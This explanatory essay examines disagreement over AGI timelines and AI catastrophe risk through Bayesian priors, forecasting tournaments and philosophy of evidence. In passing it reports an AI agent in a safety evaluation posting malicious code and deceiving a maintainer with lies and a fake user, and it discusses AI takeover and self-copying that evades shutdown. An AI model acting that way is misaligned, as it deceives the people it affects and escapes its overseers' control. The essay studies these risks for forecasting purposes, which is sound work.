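Forecasters' median dates still differ by decades. The table compares forecasts from 2025 and early 2026 by Kokotajlo; Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI.

| Forecaster | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 |
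| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a human | 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |

The forecasts are for different events, which accounts for some of the spread. They have also changed over time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved later and Erdil's earlier, as one would expect if both were responding to the same evidence from different starting points.

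Some forecasters argue that people should adopt a wide distribution rather than pick a side in this dispute. One reason is that a person with a narrow distribution has to assume that equally well-informed people, some with expertise the person lacks, are very unlikely to be right. The other is that individual forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo considers 2028 the most probable year for advanced AI to arrive, yet he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

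One simple way to follow this advice is to take a weighted average of several forecasters' distributions, known as a linear pool. But their disagreement is an imperfect guide to how wide the distribution should be, because forecasters read the same evidence and one another's work and may make the same mistake. The result also depends on which forecasters the analyst includes.

A single date leaves out most of the uncertainty in a forecast. A policymaker who hears "four years" will probably take it to mean between three and five, but under Kokotajlo's distribution AGI could come next year or in about 24 years. A wide distribution also affects plans. One proponent of wide distributions has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead, with about a 1 in 5 chance that AI transforms the world within five years. On those numbers, a book that needs five years to have an effect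 keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were no concern.

Another forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. This forecaster agrees that the range of dates is wide but thinks most people should plan for the early ones, because those futures are more dangerous and current work would influence them more.

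## How much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from priors?

Suppose two people agree that all the evidence about AI favours "AI will cause a catastrophe this century" over "it won't" by 10 to 1. Before considering that evidence, one put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01% and the other at 10%. Multiplying each person's odds by 10 raises the first probability to about 0.1% and the second to about 53%, so they still disagree widely even though they read the evidence identically. To reach 53%, the first person would need evidence that favoured a catastrophe by about 11,000 to 1.

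The same final gap can arise between people who share a prior. If both had begun at 1%, they would end in the same two places if one thought the evidence was about 10 to 1 against a catastrophe and the other thought it was 110 to 1 in favour. On the log-odds scale, the two sources of disagreement add up:

gap in final log-odds = gap in prior log-odds + gap in log Bayes factors

People's final probabilities alone don't show whether they disagree because of their priors or because they interpret the evidence differently. The best evidence on this question comes from studies that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together.

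### Two attempts at persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part over four months. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

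Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report a forecasting tournament's estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The AI experts also disagreed with one another, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.25% to 12%, a more than 50-fold difference in the odds. Few people changed their minds during the tournament.

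One possible explanation was that participants had too many other questions to absorb the arguments about AI. The institute therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the two groups, 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap between the groups doesn't show how far experts in general disagree.

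Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between their odds fell from about 330 to about 210, closing only 8% of the gap on the log scale. Some of that narrowing had little to do with the discussions, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

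Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The definition of catastrophe explains more. When the organisers asked instead for the chance that over 60% of people would die within some five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%, and the odds differed by a factor of about 47.

### The search for a decisive question

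The organisers also asked participants to find cruxes, questions whose answers would come by 2030 and change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

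That small figure is partly a matter of arithmetic. By Bayes' theorem,

P(catastrophe | event) = P(event | catastrophe) × P(catastrophe) / P(event)

and since the first factor can't exceed 1, an event can multiply someone's probability of catastrophe by at most 1/P(event). A sceptic at 0.12% who gives an event a 10% chance can't rise above 1.2% when it happens. To jump to 20%, the sceptic would have to see something they had given a chance of 0.6% or less. Few people would propose such an improbable event as a test.

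No such limit applies to the concerned group's 20%. A concerned forecaster could think it quite likely that some future observation will reassure them, such as decades of safe experience with very capable AI, but little of that experience can accumulate by 2030.

The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities dominate public argument but were weak cruxes for both groups.

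### Starting points and readings of the evidence

The groups agreed more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life very unhappy. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

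Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining gap to general views about the world. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Each group took its prior from a different reference class.

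The participants also disagreed about how to read the evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. For these sceptics, such an argument for danger has a Bayes factor close to 1, even if they follow it carefully. They said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them more.

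The study can't show what percentage of the gap comes from each source, and the boundary between the sources is partly a choice. For example, the history of mammals is a prior for people who begin their reasoning with it, but evidence for people who consider it later. Still, eight weeks of shared reading barely changed either group's views, which suggests that few of them disagreed because they lacked some fact the others had. Social influence may also have played a part, since one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

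### What has happened since

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities the groups had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
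| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we divide the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiply the four ratios, we get a Bayes factor of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. That overstates the evidence, because all four results reflect the same surprise, faster progress in language models. A single row gives a factor of 2 to 4. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over the following 18 months, with superforecasters and the public underestimating progress the most.

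But the experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than the superforecasters did, and the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The institute found no significant correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The results are therefore a reason to distrust the sceptics' expectation of slow progress in AI, but they are little evidence of whether fast progress is deadly.

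Newer surveys help separate those two questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel of experts estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Two people who accept both figures and disagree only about the speed of progress can differ by at most a factor of five, so that disagreement can explain only a small part of a gap like the one in 2023.

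Disagreement remains large even within the panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in the panel's forecasts, over all questions, to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Public estimates in late 2026

The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. At the start of his lectures in Toronto in November, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in control and people could not stop them. A week later, Patel asked him for a figure, and he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1% (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

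The table compares his estimates with others. Those from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and language models come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also cites the figure from Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Extinction or lasting collapse caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | The same | By 2100 | 20% |
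| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 5% |
| Four language models, 2026 | The same | By 2100 | 12.3% |
| Amodei | Human extinction, in the institute's description | Next few decades | 25% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover, if development continues as fast as possible | Within three years | About 50% |

These are different events, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, though Christiano thinks many deaths reasonably likely. Still, the estimates for the next year differ widely. The language models' median probability of an AI catastrophe within 12 months is 0.01%, and this figure and Christiano's almost exactly match the two starting points in the opening example.

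Part of the difference is about timing. Christiano thinks there is about a one in three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year if nobody slows down. If all the risk comes from superintelligence, his 10% estimate implies at least a 30% chance of takeover once it exists. Someone who accepts the 30% but thinks superintelligence has only a 1% chance of arriving within a year would put the risk at 0.3%.

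Christiano's account suggests that evidence influenced his view. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. These results are mainly evidence about capability. How dangerous a very capable system would be is a separate judgement, on which the prior can have more influence.

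The language models' figures don't settle the matter. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to other kinds of questions. The four models' estimates for 2050 range from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models may also share errors, as those that supplied regression priors did.

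### Is this century unusually influential?

A more general argument, about how likely any particular century is to decide humanity's future, underlies the one about AI. In a 2019 essay, *Are We Living at the Most Influential Time in History?*, the philosopher William MacAskill defined the most influential time as, roughly, the one when a given amount of effort could do the most good for the long-term future. He argued that if civilisation lasts for N centuries, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1/N. If N is a million, believing that ours is the most influential would require extraordinary evidence, and he thought the available arguments fell well short. He added that people's power to shape the future has grown with their knowledge, so later centuries may well have more of that power.

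Toby Ord, a philosopher who put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years in his book *The Precipice*, replied that the conclusion came mostly from this prior. He argued that when a quantity can extend indefinitely in one direction, the prior should decline in that direction instead of staying flat up to an arbitrary cutoff. Some decisive events, such as extinction, can also happen only once, so an early one rules out later ones.

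One such prior comes from Laplace's rule, with centuries as the trials. After n centuries without a decisive event, the chance of one in the next century is 1/(n + 2). The table compares several versions, and its last column shows how strong the evidence must be to raise the probability to 10%.

| Prior | Chance that this century is decisive | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Even over people, if a million centuries each hold 100 times as many people as ours | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
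| Even over a million centuries | 1 in 1 million | 110,000 |
| Laplace's rule, counting from the first *Homo sapiens* (2,000 centuries) | 1 in 2,002 | 220 |
| Laplace's rule, counting from the start of farming (100 centuries) | 1 in 102 | 11 |
| Laplace's rule, counting from the Industrial Revolution (3 centuries) | 1 in 5 | None |

Evidence of 10 to 1 would raise the prior in the fourth row to about 9%, but the one in the second row to only 1 in 100,000. Ord's approach has the same weakness as Davidson's AGI forecast, since the answer depends heavily on when the count begins. Someone could also keep the even prior and treat our early position in history as evidence. If they did this consistently, they would reach the same answer, so whether our early position is called evidence or part of the prior matters less than the assumption that early centuries are special.

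A more basic problem is that the even prior assumes civilisation will last a million centuries, which it won't if AI destroys it in this one. Using the prior to argue that extinction is improbable therefore assumes the point in dispute. The prior is a stronger argument against the claim that people alive today will permanently fix the values of a civilisation that survives.

### Are the numbers fit for policy?

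Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't rely on any of these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways, and that each fails for extinction caused by AI. The first is to count similar past cases, but they consider the available cases too different from AI. The second is to derive the probability from a reliable model. This works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, but no comparable model exists for AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

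A good track record wouldn't help much, they argue, because exaggerating the probability of rare events barely changes a forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, to reliably identify the better one. Even if they answer the same questions, it would take roughly 100,000.

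They also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to forecast it. This selection effect is plausible, but the scored questions show that forecasters can also guess too low, at least about AI progress. The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and 1 in 15 million with another.

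Hickman replies that people who refuse to give a probability still rely on one (*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, 2024). For example, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting AI could increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Words such as "negligible" also imply a probability, but readers disagree about which number they mean.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a loss of 1,000 units. It is worth its cost if the chance of that loss is above 0.2%, so the concerned group's estimate of 20% would justify it, but the sceptics' 0.12% wouldn't. A government that declines on grounds of cost is acting as if the probability were below 0.2%, whether or not it names a figure. If the loss were 10,000 units, the threshold would fall to 0.02%, and both groups' estimates would justify the precaution. One sceptic in the collaboration similarly wrote that a 1% and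 a 25% chance of disaster were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection, which Hickman's reply doesn't fully answer. They hold that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Stating a probability openly lets others challenge it but doesn't give them a reason to accept it. Someone who loses money under a restriction on AI models is entitled to ask where the 20% came from, and may not be satisfied to learn that it came from a different reference class.

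*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, suggests reporting two numbers instead of one. Suppose you know that a die has a star on one side and none on two others, but you know nothing about the remaining three. The "belief" that a star will come up is 1/6, and its "plausibility" is 4/6. Unlike a single probability, the pair shows how much is unknown. But a policymaker needs a further rule when the two numbers point to different actions, as in robust Bayesian analysis.

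### What could bring the camps together?

If the two groups differed only in their priors, new evidence would move both by the same amount on the log-odds scale, but it could widen the gap between them in percentage points. Suppose both saw evidence that they considered 100 times as likely if AI was heading for catastrophe as if it was not. The sceptics would rise from 0.12% to 11% and the concerned group from 20% to 96%, so the gap would grow from 20 points to 85. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would leave them at 0.001% and 0.25%, and their dispute would hardly matter in practice. Bringing both above 90% would take alarming evidence of about 10,000 to 1.

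Forecasters could find out whether they read the evidence differently by recording their expectations in advance. Each would state how probable an event is if AI is heading for catastrophe and how probable it is otherwise, and the ratio of the two is that forecaster's Bayes factor. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports an incident that Christiano described in Toronto, in which an AI agent undergoing a safety evaluation posted malicious code online, then used lies and a fake user to win over the person who maintained the software. A worried forecaster might have given such an incident a 90% chance in a dangerous world and 30% in a safe one, for a Bayes factor of 3. A sceptic who expected clumsy misbehaviour in either world might have said 90% for both, for a Bayes factor of 1. With the numbers already recorded, neither could adjust them afterwards to protect a conclusion.

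Hickman proposes something similar with an imaginary cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. One person puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and gives the attack a 1% chance, while the other puts the risk at 10% and gives the attack an 80% chance. In her example, the attack raises the first person's estimate to one in a thousand and the second's to 10.2%. The first figure must be a mistake, since an event with a 1% chance can raise a probability at most a hundredfold, here to 1 in 10,000. Her general point still holds, because the attack would surprise only the first person and so could change that person's estimate by a much larger factor. Stating beliefs as numbers also makes it possible to check whether they are consistent, which is hard to do with words like "unlikely".

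## Is there one right prior for a given body of evidence?

The two groups of forecasters who spent eight weeks studying AI risk together read much the same material, yet their final odds differed by a factor of about 200. Perhaps at least one group reasoned badly, or perhaps the evidence allows more than one reasonable answer. In philosophy, uniqueness is the claim that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of degrees of belief, and permissivism is the denial of that claim.

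By Bayes' theorem, a prior and the evidence together determine the posterior, so two Bayesians with the same total evidence can differ only if they started from different priors. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, sorts the possible views by how many starting priors they allow. The most permissive view allows any prior that obeys the rules of probability, the strictest allows only one, and many views lie in between. Some philosophers might also hold that each person has a single correct prior, which differs from person to person.

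### What coherence requires

Subjective Bayesians treat probabilities as personal opinions and ask only that they be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Bruno de Finetti defended this requirement with an argument about bets. He treated a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Someone who gives an operation a 60% chance of succeeding and a 60% chance of failing would pay 60 cents for a ticket on each outcome. Only one ticket can pay out, so this person spends $1.20 to receive $1. De Finetti proved that prices allow a guaranteed loss like this one if and only if they break the rules of probability.

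The argument barely restricts the choice of prior. Prices of 60 and 40 cents avoid a certain loss, but so do prices of 1 and 99 cents. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, also points out that the argument works only if the bets are tiny or if every extra dollar is worth the same to the person betting. Someone who believes a coin is fair might still refuse to spend $50,000 on a ticket that pays $100,000 if the coin lands heads.

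Savage instead derived probabilities from rules for consistent choice among actions of any kind, but his rules don't single out one prior either. He accepted that they don't guarantee agreement "among all honest and freely communicating people, even in principle". This didn't trouble him, because he thought some real disagreements don't come from dishonesty, bad reasoning or poor communication.

Critics complain that this view permits crazy beliefs. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti's Objectivity*, replies that people's probabilities should take full account of what they know and aim to describe the world well, so "subjective" doesn't mean "anything goes". This demand is reasonable, but the betting argument doesn't support it, since someone can ignore most of what they know and still avoid a guaranteed loss.

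An example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how little coherence rules out. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Both hypotheses gave these observations a probability of 1, so Bayes' theorem leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. Someone who initially thinks "grue" is 100 times as probable as "green" will still think so after seeing a million green emeralds, and will expect those first examined in 2050 to be blue. As Meacham explains, the example counts against accepting every coherent prior, but it doesn't show that only one is acceptable.

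### Can evidence fix the answer?

Objective Bayesians hold that evidence determines what a rational person should believe. Edwin Jaynes, who developed the maximum entropy rule, argued that two people with the same information must assign the same probabilities. In his 2010 book *In Defence of Objective Bayesianism*, the philosopher Jon Williamson argues that degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability, agree with known frequencies, and otherwise be spread as evenly as possible over the basic possibilities.

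Suppose a surgeon knows only that between 30% and 60% of similar patients die. The surgeon's probability of death should then lie in that range, and treating death and survival equally makes it 50%. Splitting survival into two outcomes would lower it to one third, just as a longer list lowered the probability of life on Sirius. Williamson accepts that the answer can depend on the language used to describe the problem, so the evidence alone doesn't determine it.

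Savage doubted that anyone would develop a satisfactory theory in which the evidence determines one right prior. He noted that two of the most prominent supporters of this view had reservations about their own work. John Maynard Keynes was not fully satisfied with his theory, and Rudolf Carnap regarded his as only a step towards a satisfactory one. The formal rules proposed since then still give different priors for something as simple as a proportion.

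Uniqueness could be true even if nobody has found the rule. The philosopher Roger White gave perhaps the strongest argument for it in 2005. Suppose a juror could rationally believe, on the same evidence, either that the defendant is guilty or that the defendant is innocent. The juror could then take a pill that induces one of these beliefs at random and end up with a rational belief either way. Weighing the evidence would have no advantage over taking the pill. White found this absurd and concluded that the same evidence can't make both beliefs rational.

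A Bayesian who already has a prior can answer White. In the simplified vaccine example, after a single case of illness, one analyst gave a 65% probability that the vaccine was effective and a colleague gave 17%. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the vaccine is effective and 0 if it isn't. The first analyst expects an error of 0.23 from stating 65% and 0.46 from stating 17%. The colleague expects 0.14 from stating 17% and 0.37 from stating 65%. Each would therefore refuse a pill that might replace their opinion with the other's. But both calculations rely on the priors the analysts already have, so they don't explain why either should have started there, and White's argument still applies to the choice of a first prior.

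The best case for permissivism also concerns first priors. Meacham imagines an agent who has just come into existence with no evidence, and asks how confident the agent should be that several thousand chickens are nearby. It is hard to believe that 10%, 70% or any other particular number is the only rational answer. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* explains that permissivists claim the benefit of the doubt because uniqueness covers every possible body of evidence, so a single exception would refute it.

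These arguments best support a view between the extremes. Someone who knows only that an event has a 50% chance of happening should surely give it a probability of 50%, though coherence doesn't require this. Meacham considers some principle of this kind plausible. Such a principle rules out many coherent priors but still allows many others.

The dispute matters less to working analysts than it may seem, because they all start with some evidence. Two analysts who share a dataset still differ in training and experience, so their total evidence differs, and they could have different priors even if uniqueness were true. Under uniqueness, different priors would show that one of them had made a mistake only if they could pool everything they knew, including years of experience that neither can put into words.

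### Does enough evidence bring people together?

Subjective Bayesians have a standard reply to the charge that their priors are arbitrary, which is that evidence eventually makes the starting point irrelevant. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 gives this reply a general form. People who agree on what is possible will, with enough shared data, come to agree in their predictions. The theorem has several conditions:

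- Both people observe the same endless sequence of data and update by Bayes' theorem.
- They give zero probability to the same events, including events that depend on the whole sequence, such as a coin landing heads more than 60% of the time in the long run.
- The agreement covers predictions of later observations. They may still disagree about hidden causes that make no difference to what anyone observes.
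- Each person's own prior gives convergence a probability of 1. Someone who doubts both priors has no such assurance.

The second condition fails if one person is certain that a coin is fair. Even after a million tosses, 70% of them heads, that person will still put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%, while a more open-minded observer will put it at 70%.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem sets no limit on how much data people will need. In the table, three people watch a coin that lands heads in 70% of tosses, and each gives a probability of heads on the next toss. Their priors are all centred on 50% and none rules out any bias, so they meet the conditions.

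| Prior | After 1,000 tosses | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Beta(5,000, 5,000) | 51.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Beta(5 million, 5 million) | 50.0% | 51.8% | 69.8% |

For any planned number of tosses, there is a prior so strong that the results will hardly change it. Savage argued more generally that, however many observations are planned, there are typically pairs of opinions, neither extreme, that nobody should expect those observations to bring close together. He also corrected the common claim that evidence leads people to the same opinion, noting that it leads them only to similar ones.

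The convergence argument therefore works best in fields with plentiful data, where the prior matters least. It is of little help to people forecasting the arrival of AGI or the risk of extinction, because they have only one history to learn from and must act before it is complete.

### Replacing one prior with a set

The statistician Peter Walley rejected the assumption that a person with little evidence should have a single probability. In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), he allowed a person's buying price for a bet to be lower than their selling price. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if an event happens. Someone who would buy it for up to 20 cents and sell it for no less than 70 cents has a lower probability of 20% and an upper probability of 70% for that event. A set of priors represents this opinion. Robust Bayesian analysis also uses sets of priors, often because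 the analyst is unsure which single prior is right, but for Walley the set can itself be the person's opinion.

In a model he published in 1996, the set for a coin contains every beta prior whose two parameters add up to a fixed number s. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss ranges

from h / (n + s) to (h + s) / (n + s)

With s = 2, the range before any tosses is 0 to 100%, which is a natural way to express ignorance. It narrows to 58 to 75% after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and to 69.9 to 70.1% after 700 in 1,000. After ten operations without a death, the range for the next patient's risk is 0 to 17%, which includes the estimates from the uniform, Jeffreys and Haldane priors.

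The main problem is that if a set of priors is wide enough to express complete ignorance, its range of predictions may never narrow. Someone who knows nothing about the coin may also have no idea how large s should be. If the set contains beta priors of every strength, then after any number of tosses, even a billion, some of them will still give heads a probability close to 0 and others a probability close to 100%. The convergence theorem implies that each prior's prediction would eventually approach the coin's true probability of heads, but at any given point some predictions have barely moved.

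The agent wondering about chickens faces the same difficulty. If its set of priors were as wide as possible, it could look at any number of farms and its answer would still be the whole range from 0 to 100%. This is a problem for a defender of uniqueness who says that the whole range is the only rational answer, even though the range seems more honest than any single number.

Fixing s avoids the problem. Walley recommended values of 1 or 2, but this means deciding that the prior should count for as much as one or two observations, and the set of priors was supposed to make that kind of choice unnecessary. A range also doesn't always determine what to do. Someone whose range is 58–75% has no clear reason to buy or sell a ticket at 65 cents.

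### The prior as an assumption to check

Andrew Gelman and other applied statisticians are less interested in which priors are rational than in what happens when a prior turns out badly. In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Yao and Gelman object to the idea that a prior is beyond criticism because it states someone's belief. They argue that if people could state their beliefs so reliably, they could look at the data and write down the posterior without using Bayes' theorem. This shows that a prior can misstate even what its owner believes. Elicited priors may still be useful, because people may judge the parts of a problem better than the whole, and Yao and Gelman credit O'Hagan with a similar defence of Bayesian methods.

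They prefer to treat both the prior and the likelihood as assumptions. The analyst calculates the posterior and, if it makes no sense, works backwards to find which assumption conflicts with what people know. For example, a flat prior produced a 99.2% probability that attractive parents have more daughters, and that result is a reason to replace the prior.

Yao and Gelman also argue that an analyst can't avoid such revisions by including every possible model in the prior from the start, because science advances by finding failures that no existing model allowed for. They imagine a computer program that fits ever larger combinations of standard models to any dataset. It would still need a separate component to look for faults, and would sometimes have to undo much of its earlier work. This also weakens the reply from convergence, since people who agree on what is possible may all have left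 out the truth.

The cost of this approach is coherence. Yao and Gelman concede that learning from a model's failures "directly conflicts with one of the usual justifications for Bayesian inference", its logical consistency. A version of the betting argument shows why. Suppose an analyst gives a trial a 50% chance of a positive result, and gives a drug an 80% probability of working if the result is positive. The analyst also has a habit of revising priors after good news, which will lower the second figure to 60%. A bookmaker who knows about the habit can proceed as follows:

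1. Before the trial, the bookmaker sells the analyst a ticket for 80 cents. It pays $1 if the drug works, and the analyst gets a refund if the trial's result isn't positive.
2. They also make a side bet at even odds, in which the analyst wins 10 cents if the result is positive and loses 10 cents if it isn't.
3. If the result is positive, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 60 cents. The analyst has lost 20 cents on the ticket and won 10 on the side bet.
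4. If the result isn't positive, the analyst gets the refund and loses the side bet.

The analyst loses 10 cents in both cases. But the bookmaker has to know in advance how the analyst will revise the prior, so nobody could plan these bets against an analyst who revises only when something unforeseen goes wrong. Yao and Gelman care most about that case. The more ordinary problem of using the same data twice remains. Yao and Gelman, who call a probability model "a tool for learning, not a suicide pact", accept the conflict as a reason to improve the method rather than abandon it.

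### French's model scientist

In *Bayesian Statistics in Scientific Induction*, French (2025) defends Bayesian methods from the viewpoint of decision analysis, which helps people make choices under uncertainty. In his account, Bayes' theorem describes what an imaginary "model scientist" would infer in a simplified world. Real scientists study this inference and then judge how far it applies to their own, more complicated world. French compares this process to learning from a religious parable.

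The prior belongs to the model scientist, so it need not match anybody's beliefs. It may represent published knowledge, approximate ignorance or a preference for simple explanations. The statistician may also choose its shape partly to make the computation easier. French is wary of using the research team's own opinions, because the team's hopes for an impressive result could outweigh the evidence. In his early work on crystals, he and a colleague based a prior on well-established theory and measurements of how such data are distributed.

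On this view, scientists can use a sensitivity analysis to compare what several model scientists with different priors would infer, without having to identify the one right prior. Only the model scientists have to be coherent, not the people who learn from them. A team that changes its planned analysis after seeing the data should therefore trust the result less, but should seldom reject it completely. French recognises that medical and pharmaceutical studies often have to follow a protocol agreed in advance.

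French also argues against the statistician Dennis Lindley's view that people should express all their uncertainty as probabilities, though he says he would dearly like it to be true. At some point a team has to decide that its model is good enough. Putting a probability on that decision being wrong would take another model, which the team would also have to judge good enough. French wants scientists to discuss such uncertainties in words.

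French thinks other statistical methods display data in informative ways but leave scientists to draw the conclusion by intuition, which can lead them to ignore base rates. He still recommends these methods for exploring data. His account gives people who are not perfectly coherent a reason to study a coherent calculation, which the betting argument alone doesn't do. But it also relies on intuition at the last step, when scientists judge how closely the model resembles reality. He advises treating the results with some caution, but has no formula for how much. He suggests that scientists publish their models' predictions alongside what later happens, so that readers can learn from experience how much to trust the models.
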